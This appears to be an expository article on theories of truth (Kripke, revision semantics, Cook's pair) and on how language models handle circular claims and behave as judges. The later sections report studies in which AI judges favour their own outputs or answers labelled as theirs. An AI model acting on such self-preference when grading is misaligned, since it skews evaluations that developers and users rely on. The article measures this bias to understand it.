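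In Gupta's puzzle, the plain statements get their values at once. B's other statements are all true, so the values of A's endorsement and accusation both depend on B's count, which has no value yet. The count would be true if we could rule out that the endorsement and the accusation are both true. But under the strong Kleene rules, the value of "both are true" depends only on the values of the two parts, and neither part has one. The three statements therefore never get a value. The reasoning that solved the puzzle used the fact that the endorsement and the accusation contradict each other, which plays no role in these rules.

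A follower of Kripke can reasonably reply that the least fixed point is only one of many. A statement that is true in some fixed points and false in others, such as the truth-teller, has no value in the least one. *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* (2024) compares what the fixed points have in common, and calls a statement "inevitable" if it is true in some fixed point and false in none, or false in some and true in none. The three disputed statements in Gupta's puzzle are inevitable. B's count, for example, cannot be false in any fixed point. If it were, A's endorsement and accusation would both have to be true, but the endorsement cannot be true if the count is false. A Kripkean can therefore choose a larger fixed point that includes the intuitive verdict.

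The other reply is to change the rules for gaps by using supervaluation, which counts a statement as true if it would be true however we filled the gaps. If we allow only consistent ways of filling them, the endorsement and the accusation are never both true, so B's count is true and the rest follows. The puzzle therefore counts against the strong Kleene least fixed point, but much less against truth-value gaps in general.

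Gupta and Belnap's broader objection concerns what a language with gaps can express. Suppose a speaker says "This statement is either false or without a value". If it has no value, the speaker seems to have described it correctly, which would make it true. Kripke's construction works only for languages that cannot express this. Revision theorists face a similar difficulty with "This statement is not categorically true", so the objection does not clearly favour them.

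### Past the finite stages

A revision sequence for a finite number n of statements about one another must eventually repeat, because there are only 2ⁿ possible hypotheses. Gupta's puzzle takes three steps. Infinite sets of statements can take more steps than there are whole numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an endless list of statements. The first is a logical truth, and each later one says that the one before it is true. A separate statement says that everything on the list is true. If we start by marking every statement false, the first item becomes true at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. At each finite step some items are still false, so the separate statement remains false. But every item eventually becomes true, so we would expect the separate statement to become true too.

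Revision theorists therefore add a stage after all the finite ones, called ω. A stage like this, with earlier stages but none immediately before it, is a limit stage. A statement that was stable before ω keeps its value there. Every item on the list is then true at ω, and the statement about the whole list becomes true at the next stage, ω + 1. The process continues to the next limit stage, ω × 2, and on through all the ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite.

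The liar has no stable value before stage ω, so revision semantics needs a rule for assigning values to unstable statements at that stage. Gupta and Belnap allow either value and consider every resulting sequence. Herzberger marks unstable statements false. Gupta originally restored their starting values.

Even a well-behaved statement may briefly change value after a limit stage. In another endless list, the first item is "Something on this list is not true", and each later item again says that the one before it is true. We start with everything false. The items become true one after another until all of them are true at ω, so the first item becomes false at ω + 1. At ω + 2 the first item is true again and the second is false, and the false value keeps moving down the list. The same thing happens after every later limit stage.

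The first item is never stable, but Gupta and Belnap call it nearly stable. A nearly stable statement may keep changing, but from some point on it changes only for a finite number of steps after each limit stage. Their system T* accepts statements that are stably true in every sequence, and their system T# accepts statements that are nearly stably true in every sequence.

The difference affects simple laws of truth, such as the law that a statement's negation is true exactly when the statement is not true. The liar and its negation have opposite values at finite stages after the first revision, but neither is stable, so the liberal rule allows both to be marked true at ω. The next revision makes them opposite again. This brief exception is enough to make the law fail under T*, but it still holds under T#.

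T# also has an awkward consequence for the second list. Every item, including the first, is nearly stably true, so under T# each particular item is true and yet some item is not. Gupta accepts results of this kind, but other revision theorists have tried to design systems that avoid them.

### The dispute between Cook and Kremer

A much shorter example that caused a dispute in the journal *Analysis* is the pair "At least one of our two statements is false" and "Both of our statements are false". The pair is consistent only if the first statement is true and the second is false. Cook (2003) objects in *Still counterintuitive* that Gupta and Belnap's theory nonetheless counts the pair as pathological, meaning that neither statement gets a categorical verdict.

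If both statements start as true, neither speaker has described the situation correctly, so both become false. Both speakers are then right, so both statements become true again, and the cycle never ends. If one statement starts as true and the other as false, the sequence reaches the consistent assignment after at most one revision and stays there. Two of the four possible starts therefore give the expected verdict, and the other two give none.

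Cook first made the charge in 2002 with a longer example. Four speakers say in turn that at least one, at least two, at least three and at least four of their statements are false. The only consistent verdict is that the first two speakers are right and the last two are wrong. If all four statements start as true, they too flip together at each revision. With an odd number of speakers, no verdict would be consistent, because exactly half the statements would have to be false.

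Michael Kremer replied on behalf of revision theory that ordinary reasoning is unsafe when statements refer to themselves. He has a point, since similar reasoning about the liar ends in contradiction. But the reasoning about Cook's pair ends in a single verdict that agrees with what both statements say, and anyone can check that verdict directly without trusting the steps that led to it. If agreeing with intuition about Gupta's puzzle counts in the theory's favour, conflicting with intuition about Cook's pair should count against it.

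Gupta and Belnap had already discussed an example of this kind, and Löwe finds it surprising that neither side mentioned this. Gupta and Belnap's solution is to consider only "fully varied" sequences. A sequence is fully varied if it includes every hypothesis that the limit rule would permit, given how the whole sequence behaves. In Cook's pair, a sequence that flips forever leaves the values of both statements open, so to be fully varied it must at some point include the hypotheses with unequal values. Once one of these occurs, revision leads to the consistent assignment and never leaves it. Every fully varied sequence therefore makes the first statement true and the second false.

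The same condition gives the expected verdict on Löwe's first observer, because A's and B's statements must eventually take different values. It rightly leaves open which of the two deniers is correct.

This answers Cook's example, but only by revising two ordinary sentences through infinitely many steps and beyond, until a restart happens to settle them. Revising the statements in turn would also work. If both start as true and we revise the second one first, it immediately becomes false and the pair is consistent. Beginning with the first statement takes longer but leads to the same verdict, as do all the other starts. The order therefore doesn't affect the result here, although it does in mutual denial. The flipping that Cook objects to comes from revising both statements at the same time, which the meaning of "true" doesn't obviously require.

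### Too many systems

The fully varied condition is one of many proposals for limit stages, and the choice between them changes the verdicts. The logician Aladdin Yaqūb considered two unrelated liar sentences, each of which says only that it is itself not true. Under Gupta and Belnap's liberal rule, their truth values flip in step in some sequences and out of step in others. When they flip in step, the claim that they have the same truth value is stably true, although nothing connects them. Yaqūb regards this as an artefact and proposed further restrictions to prevent it. Herzberger's rule makes the problem worse because it marks both sentences false at ω. They then flip in step from that stage on, whatever their starting values, and the claim that they have the same truth value becomes categorically true.

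The choice between T* and T# involves a similar trade-off. T# keeps the law about negation, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kremer argues that only T* makes truth behave classically whenever there is no vicious circularity. Gupta and Belnap had claimed that advantage for revision theory in general, and they do not commit to either system. If a theory is meant to explain something as basic as truth, Löwe asks, "shouldn't it provide answers that do not depend on such minor details?"

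Rivello's *Revision without revision sequences* collects two further complaints. The first is about what the stages represent. Gupta described the revision rule as a way to improve on a proposed list of truths, but a statement that looks stable at one limit stage may lose its value later, and he conceded that some improvements are only apparent. The second is about complexity. Even someone who knew every fact that isn't about truth, and could carry out arbitrarily long deductions without error, could not always recognize which statements about arithmetic are stably true. This is a serious problem for a theory of what people grasp when they understand the word "true", but it has little bearing on Gupta's two speakers, whose case can be worked out in three steps with a table. Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* studies definitions for which a finite process is always enough.

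Rivello's remedy is to drop the long sequences. We run the finite stages from each starting hypothesis and collect the statements that stabilize at the same value every time. We then keep those values fixed and start again with the rest. The collection only grows, as in Kripke's construction, so we never have to choose values for unstable statements at a limit. This handles Gupta's puzzle in the first round. If the method admits every starting hypothesis, it would still give no verdict on Cook's pair, because the values flip forever from two of the four starting hypotheses.

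Another way to choose between systems is to ask what people use the word "true" for. In *The Concept of Truth*, Gupta (2026) argues for a particular logic from the functions of truth in everyday thinking. He then uses it against deflationism, the view that the concept of truth serves only a logical role. Deflationists commonly hold that calling a statement true adds nothing to it, and Gupta argues that such claims about content have only limited validity. In revision semantics, they can fail for the liar, because under any one hypothesis "The liar is true" has the opposite value to the liar itself, so the two cannot have the same content there. If the argument from everyday use succeeds, it gives a reason to prefer one logic regardless of how well that logic handles puzzles.

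Löwe suggests treating the pattern of revision as the analysis, instead of searching for the one correct list of true statements. The liar is problematic because no hypothesis about it is stable, while the truth-teller is problematic because two conflicting hypotheses are. Calling both "undefined" hides this difference. The patterns also distinguish paradoxes from one another, since the liar returns to its starting value after two steps and the mixed pair after four. For Cook's pair, having only one stable hypothesis is enough for a verdict, even though some starting guesses never reach it.

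This removes the need to choose a limit rule, but it also makes revision unnecessary for Cook's pair, because the only stable hypothesis is the only consistent assignment, which a direct search would have found, as Löwe acknowledges. The patterns are more informative when there are several consistent assignments or none. But they still don't provide a general rule for a judge who has to mark a single statement true or false. The pattern for mutual denial, for example, gives no reason to prefer either speaker.

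## How do language models handle circular claims, and how far does the theory fit them?

Kripke's method and revision semantics can both miss a verdict that a search for consistent assignments would find. Language models miss such verdicts too. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, found that they often report a contradiction where there is none, and gives this example:

- A says that B's statement is true.
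- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's is true.

If A's statement is true, then B's is true and C's is false, which agrees with what all three say. If A's statement is false, then B's is false, so C's must be true. But C says that B's statement is true, which it isn't. So only the first assignment is consistent. Kripke's method never reaches it, because each statement can get a value only after another does.

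### Contradictions that are not there

Bae built 144 systems of this kind, with four to six statements each. The models classified one chosen statement in each system as true, false, "underdetermined" (true in some consistent assignments and false in others) or "inconsistent" (no consistent assignment exists). The prompt explained the labels and asked for brief reasoning before the answer. The main comparison uses 56 systems with exactly one consistent assignment, so "inconsistent" is always wrong for them.

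Circular systems are hard and oddly worded, so errors on them wouldn't show that circularity caused the errors. Bae therefore wrote two other versions of each system with the same solution. A grounded twin replaces enough references with their correct values to break every loop. In the example, B's "C's statement is false" could become "TRUE". A's value would then follow from B's, and C's from A's and B's. A constraint twin expresses the original system's conditions as formulas about named variables, without mentioning truth.

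The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrongly "inconsistent".

| Model | Circular system | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4 | 43.8 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.5 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Average | 45.3 | 14.3 | 8.9 |

The average gap between circular systems and grounded twins is 31 percentage points. The gap for Llama 3.2 11B could be due to chance, since that model also labeled many grounded twins inconsistent.

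Neither difficulty nor unfamiliar text explains the gap. The constraint twins were harder than the circular systems (the models got 18 percent right, against 32 percent), but the models' usual mistake on the twins was to answer "underdetermined". The circular prompts were also more predictable to all four models, word by word, than the grounded ones. The gap stayed about the same when Bae replaced true and false statements with registers that are on or off.

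Bae infers that the models follow references one at a time, much as Kripke's method does, and treat a failure to reach a value as a sign of contradiction. This works for the liar paradox but gives the wrong answer for any circular system that has a consistent assignment of truth values. The models called 64 percent of the paradoxical systems inconsistent, but also 43 percent of the circular systems that had at least one such assignment.

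Revision semantics predicts these answers less well. In 15 of the 56 systems, revision ends at the same assignment from every starting guess, so a model that reasoned by revision should find no problem with them. Llama 3.3 70B called 43 percent of these 15 inconsistent, compared with 55 percent of the other circular systems and 8 percent of the grounded twins. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern. Bae had not planned this comparison, but the contrast with the grounded twins is large.

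To see whether the models had worked out the answer internally, Bae found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates true from false sums. Just after the question, activity along that direction reflected the right answer for many grounded twins, but was no better than chance for circular systems. The signal was also weak for grounded twins whose answers took several steps to reach, yet the models called these twins "inconsistent" 31 points less often than circular systems. A missing internal answer is therefore not enough to produce a false report of contradiction, so the overall difference in signal supports the inference less than it first appears to. The measurement also comes before the model writes any reasoning, so it can't detect values that the model works out in writing.

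The evidence is weakest for the claim that the trouble comes from ungrounded statements rather than from circularity itself. Every circular system in the main comparison is also ungrounded, and only a set of 64 natural-language items separates the two properties. On those items, models answered "inconsistent" 23 points more often for ungrounded statements than for grounded self-referential ones. Most of that difference came from statements whose correct value was false, which may simply sound contradictory.

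Results from four open models, the largest of them from 2024, also don't show how common the error is among the best current systems. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, made the error on one in eight circular systems.

### Knights and knaves

In an older kind of puzzle that tests a similar skill, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. If everyone makes one statement, calling a speaker a knave amounts to calling that speaker's statement false, so a solution assigns true or false to every statement consistently.

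*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives an example in which Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver were a knave, Zoey would be right and therefore a knight. Both halves of Oliver's statement would then be false, so the whole statement would be true, but a knave can't say anything true. Oliver is therefore a knight, which makes Zoey's claim false and Zoey a knave.

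In 2024 most models handled circular claims poorly. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) tested six open models on 2,400 puzzles. Without worked examples, the best of them, Llama 3 70B, solved about 30 percent of the three-speaker puzzles, where guessing would have solved 13 percent, and at most 11 percent of the six-speaker ones, where guessing would have solved 2 percent. The weaker models often misunderstood what lying implies, while the stronger ones mostly made mistakes when working out what follows if a statement is false. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) tested 17 leading models. Apart from OpenAI's o1, none solved more than 70 percent of two-speaker puzzles or more than 11 percent of eight-speaker ones.

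Small models now do much better. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 700 puzzles with two to eight speakers. The models solved 53 to 58 percent before being trained on 300 puzzles and 85 to 93 percent afterward. During training, a logic solver (a program that checks formulas exactly) examined each reasoning step, and the model earned rewards for valid steps that added something new. Qwen3-8B improved from 56 to 77 percent when rewarded only for final answers, and to 93 percent when also rewarded for steps. Larger models can probably do better still, though Ali and colleagues didn't test any frontier models.

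A high score on these puzzles doesn't rule out phantom paradoxes. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, so the model never has to decide whether one exists.

Bae suggests having the model translate circular statements into formulas and leaving the rest to a solver, but Ali and colleagues' results suggest caution. They tried Logic-LM, a system that works this way, with the same four models, and it solved only 4 to 9 percent of the puzzles. The solver makes no mistakes, but it can't correct a bad translation, and small models evidently translate badly.

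### Rounds of grading as a revision sequence

Bae's experiments concern one model reading a fixed set of statements. When judges grade each other over several rounds, each round is only partly like a step in a revision sequence, with the current verdicts as the hypothesis. This comparison is an inference that neither Bae nor Gupta and Belnap make.

In a hypothetical case, two judges each always reverse the other's last verdict. This is the same rule that applies to two speakers who call each other's statements false, so the judges' verdicts flip together forever if they start out agreeing and never change if they start out disagreeing. The theory correctly predicts the flipping and that it depends on the opening verdicts.

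If one judge checks the Concorde's passenger list and two others each grade the verdict before theirs, the revision rule corrects one more verdict each round, as it did in the earlier exchange about the aircraft. Without the passenger list or some other fact to start from, more rounds add no information about the aircraft.

When language models judge each other in rounds, each verdict is a new statement about an earlier one, so the verdicts are seldom circular in the logician's sense. A paradox can arise only if a judge makes a claim that also covers later statements. The verdicts are more like the successive hypotheses of a revision sequence than like the liar sentence.

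Real judges also depart from the revision rule because they are noisy, whereas the rule always gives the same output for the same input. When Bae reran 256 items with settings that should have produced the same answers, changing only how many items the computer processed at once, 81 of the final labels changed.

Even occasional random errors change what happens over many rounds. Suppose each of the two contrarian judges has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong verdict by accident in any round. Exactly one of them errs in 9.5 percent of rounds (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If the judges are flipping together, such an error leaves them on opposite sides and the flipping stops. If they are already on opposite sides, it starts the flipping again. Neither pattern lasts, and after enough rounds the opening verdicts no longer affect the outcome.

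Graded scores can stop the oscillation. The same two judges could score the claim from 0 to 1, with each moving halfway from its own last score towards 1 minus the other's. If both start at 1, both move halfway towards 0, reaching 0.5, and stay there. The panel has then settled, but its score gives no information about the claim.

The revision rule also uses only the current truth values and the content of each statement. Judges in a discussion read new arguments each round, and a good argument may change a verdict for reasons that the earlier verdicts don't capture. Judges may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Asked whether A's criticism of B is wrong, a judge may instead decide whether B's answer seems good, or favour whichever text comes first. Revision semantics describes what follows if judges evaluate exactly the content of each statement, so it cannot predict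 the verdicts of judges who do something else.

### Probabilities from revision

One of these differences, between two truth values and a graded score, looks easier to bridge. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, give each statement a probability equal to how often it is true in a revision sequence. For the first n stages, this is

RelFreqₙ(S) = (number of stages at which S is true) / n

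and the probability is the value this fraction approaches as n grows. The liar alternates between true and false, so it gets 1/2. A statement that repeats the pattern true, true, false gets 2/3.

Bae's three speakers happen to produce that pattern. If all three statements start as true, revision gives:

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | T | T | T |
| 1 | T | F | F |
| 2 | F | T | F |
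| 3 | T | T | T |

The sequence then repeats, so A's and B's statements each get a probability of 2/3 and C's gets 1/3. Seven of the eight possible starts lead into this loop, and the eighth is the consistent assignment, in which A's and B's statements are true and C's is false. Revision from the other seven never reaches that assignment, but the probabilities still favour it. In Cook's pair, however, both statements get 1/2 if they start with the same value, although the only consistent assignment makes the first true and the second false.

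For some statements, the fraction never settles on a single value. If a statement changes only at stages 3, 9, 27 and so on, each new run is twice as long as everything before it, so the fraction keeps rising to 2/3 or more and falling back to 1/3 or less. Campbell-Moore and colleagues handle such cases, and the stages that come after all the finite ones, with a mathematical device that specifies which finite samples of stages count as enough. Different choices of this device can give different probabilities. The problem doesn't arise for a finite group of statements, because its revision sequence always ends in a loop.

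The project began with Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, which requires a statement S and the claim that S is true to have the same probability:

Pr(S) = Pr("S" is true)

This alone fixes the probability of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." The sentence denies its own truth, so its probability is one minus the probability that it is true. The two probabilities must also be equal, so both are 1/2.

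The resulting numbers resemble a judge's scores but measure something different. Campbell-Moore and colleagues say they are neither degrees of belief nor chances in the usual sense. A judge's score of 0.5 for the Concorde claim reflects uncertainty about what kind of flight it was. In revision semantics the claim is false and gets 0, because the theory takes the facts as given. Only ungrounded statements get intermediate values, and judges rarely have to assess those.

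The two kinds of number may still be related, since Campbell-Moore and colleagues suggest that people who know a statement's probability in this sense should believe it to the same degree. Leitgeb's equation could also serve as a check on AI judges, although he didn't propose that use. A judge that gives a claim 70 percent and "That claim is true" 55 percent is incoherent, whether or not the claim is true. Passing the check would show only that a judge's scores are consistent with each other.

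### Is one model's endorsement of another circular?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that a model's approval of another model's claim gives no reason to believe it. Unlike the comparison with revision sequences, this one is explicitly about AI judges. The argument is conceptual and involves no experiments. It assumes a system with three features:

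1. The system treats what the main model writes and what its tools return as the same kind of proposition.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is another language model.
3. Text from a language model can affect whether the system asserts a claim, qualifies it or declines to make it.

Suppose the main model claims that a task is risky, and a second model, called as a "risk expert", agrees. The system records the agreement as an observation and upgrades the claim, although nobody has observed anything. Romanchuk and Bondar call this circular justification and conclude that it is unavoidable in such systems. They argue that a stronger second model wouldn't help, because it would still produce propositions, not observations. They propose labeling tools by what they do. A database query observes the world, a sorting program computes something from observations,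 and a language model generates claims, which the system should never record as observations.

The labelling is sensible and would help anyone who later has to trace a decision back to evidence. But a justification is circular only if the claim and the endorsement each depend on the other, and the argument shows only that they are the same kind of thing. By the same reasoning, one doctor's second opinion on another's diagnosis would be circular, since both are opinions.

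Endorsement can also be evidence without being an observation. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Its approval triples the odds that a claim is true (0.9 / 0.3), which raises a probability of 50 percent to 75 percent. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that they are asking what justifies a claim, not what makes it probable. By their definition, only new observations or validated rules of inference can add justification, and their argument depends mostly on that definition. The definition also allows judges that look things up or run code to add justification, since they make new observations.

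The calculation depends on the judge's error rates for the particular claims the first model makes. If the judge has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first model, it may accept that model's false claims as often as its true ones, and the judge's approval is then no evidence that a claim is true. A stronger judge can help, contrary to Romanchuk and Bondar, but only if it catches mistakes that the first model makes.

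Endorsement is truly circular when it runs in both directions. If two models each say only that the other's statement is true, they form a ring with two consistent assignments: both statements true or both false. A system that trusts A because B vouches for it, and B because A does, has no reason to conclude that both statements are true rather than both false. Romanchuk and Bondar don't use the logic of truth ascriptions, so applying it to their charge of circularity is also an inference, but the charge is correct in this case.

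## Does one AI judge give the same verdict twice?

The models Bae tested often changed their answers when Bae reran the same logic items. Most AI judges have a more ordinary task, such as choosing the better of two answers. Researchers test these judges by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and checking whether the verdict changes.

*Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Wang et al., 2023) showed that swapping two answers can change an AI judge's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) confirmed this. It found that GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, but that AI judges also favoured answers because of their position or length. It also named a judge's preference for its own output "self-enhancement bias", which most researchers now call self-preference.

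### Running the same case again

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that an AI judge often gives different verdicts on the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, so its verdict should stay the same. On 500 difficult prompts, four judges from Google and Anthropic compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer. Each judge did the whole job ten times with the answers in the same order.

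Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs on the same case that give different verdicts. It was 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A likely cause of the flips is that servers process many users' requests together, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded, but the study did not isolate this cause.

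Verdicts change mostly on close calls. In one trial, Gemini judged 50 prompts ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. These changes mostly cancel out when the verdicts are added up, and in the full test Gemini picked the same top models in every run. A developer who looks only at the ranking would therefore miss the changes, which still matter to someone who needs a verdict on a single claim.

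Judges are less consistent at ordinary temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of runs went against the majority verdict, although the rate for a typical pair was 4 to 6 percent. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which may have caused some of these flips. The two studies also calculate flip rates differently. If a judge's verdicts split nine to one over ten runs, Yagubyan's flip rate is 10 percent, but Ayyagari's is 20 percent because it measures how many pairs of runs disagree, in this case 9 of 45.

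Changing a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts more than rerunning it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares a base judge design with short and long variants. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed about 18 percent of its verdicts between the base and long versions, and its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 82.3 percent. GPT-5.5 changed 2 percent of its verdicts.

### Swapping the answers

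Suppose three judges compare the two answers about the Concorde, first with "commercial flight" at the top and then with "test flight" at the top. We give the correct answer 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie.

| Judge | "Commercial" first | "Test" first | Average for "commercial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | commercial | commercial | 1 |
| Always picks the first answer | commercial | test | 0.5 |
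| Sees no difference | tie | tie | 0.5 |

The second judge's verdict depends entirely on the order, but averaging its two runs gives it the same score as the third judge, whose verdict doesn't depend on the order at all. Averaging stops the order from helping either answer, but it also hides this fault, so a careful report gives the number of verdicts that changed with the order as well as the average.

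*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change like the second judge's a position flip. Finding one normally requires running the judge twice. The paper shows that a simple classifier trained on a judge's internal activity can predict from a single run which comparisons are likely to flip.

A judge can flip often without favouring either position overall. Imagine 100 comparisons in which a judge picks the first answer both times in 10, the second answer both times in another 10, and the same answer in both orders in the remaining 80. It has flipped on 20 percent of the comparisons, but the first answer has won exactly half of the 200 runs. Norman and colleagues therefore report two figures, the flip rate and the position bias:

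position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

On MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. The median flip rate was about 9 percent on MT-Bench and 17 percent on the harder JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower flip rates on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

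A judge that gives the same verdict when rerun may still change it when the order of the options is reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's reruns. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which had judges compare summaries of news articles in both orders, its verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, and it favored the second summary much less strongly.

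The direction of the bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in Yagubyan's study it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction based on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

A common remedy is to run both orders and call the result a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that this helped on MT-Bench, where people sometimes call two answers equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human verdicts rose from 63.5 to 68.2 percent. On LLMBar, a test in which one answer is always clearly better and the other only looks appealing, the remedy lowered all five judges' scores, and GPT-4o fell from 73.4 to 62.3 percent. A tie is never correct on LLMBar, so a judge that is right in only one order gets no credit for that pair, while its single runs would be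 right half the time.

Reducing the disagreement first works better. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to score written criteria and reason step by step before choosing, the share of ties under this rule fell from 32.8 to 12.5 percent. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0 percent, with a plain prompt and no swap, to 69.5 percent.

### Longer answers and neater ones

Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so to test for length bias, researchers need pairs in which the extra words add nothing. Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer version minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one, so a judge that treated them as equal would score 0.

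Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40 percent of their length, so that the longer version was better. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time, so Claude could still recognize missing content despite its preference for brevity on the padded answers.

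Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest length biases in Soumik's test. The most likely explanation is that the answers in their test came from real models and differed in many ways besides length. A slight preference for length may rarely decide such a comparison, but it can decide nearly every comparison between answers that differ only in length. If so, length bias would matter most when two answers are almost equally good.

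Layout had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When shown the same content as plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type, four of the five AI judges strongly preferred the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias was +0.76 and Claude Sonnet 4's was +0.68, while GPT-4o's was only +0.10. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while the four AI judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide enough that readability probably doesn't explain all of the AI judges' preference.

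### The judge's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models preferred their own summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognizing their own text favoured it more. This preference would be a serious problem for developers who use a model to grade its own training, but a judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better.

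On the seven-point scale used in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work, the largest gap among ten judges. But nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's work highly too. Grok 4.3 rated its own work 0.67 points lower than other models' work.

One way to separate a judge's bias from the quality of an answer is to use an independent standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gave its own answer and subtracts a trusted "gold" score for the same answer. Only the excess counts as self-preference, so the result depends on how good the gold scores are.

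Even with a correct standard, there is a second problem. A judge that got a question wrong often can't recognize the right answer either, and it may vote for its own wrong answer simply by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this in three steps:

1. They find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and record how often the judge still votes for its own.
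2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question that was also worse than the reference, and ask the judge again.
3. They subtract the second rate from the first.

excess = P(votes for its own worse answer) − P(votes for another model's worse answer)

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained. In the setup that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries 49 percent of the time on one set of news articles. It voted for other models' worse summaries 18 percentage points more often, so there was no sign of self-preference.

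But some of the bias was real. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65 percent of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Overall results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only answers that made the same mistake, which suggests that the models weren't just favoring more convincing answers. Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

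Chae and colleagues tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task that removed writing style. Each model picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and all ten then rated the selections without knowing who had made them. Two judges gave nearly everything the same few scores. The other eight favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points, after adjusting for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness. This result doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary prose, where a judge may recognize its own style.

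The results changed when Chae and colleagues labelled the selections. They paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed the difference. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. With research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Telling a judge who wrote an answer can therefore create a bias that a blind comparison would not have.

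A judge might also favour models from its own provider. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports no such leniency, on the grounds that each judge agreed least with human experts about those models. But a judge that was too generous to them would also disagree with the experts, so low agreement alone doesn't rule out leniency.

### Do the choices form a ranking?

A judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its verdicts form a loop, and no ranking fits them all. This can happen even if swapping the order in which each pair of answers is shown never changes a verdict.

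Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, test for both faults without any human verdicts. They took 650 questions from two existing collections and had AI models write six answers to each, giving 15 pairs per question. The judges then compared every pair in both orders, each time choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. A judge that ignores the order gives the same verdict both times.

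The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs that fail this condition:

IPI = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / 15

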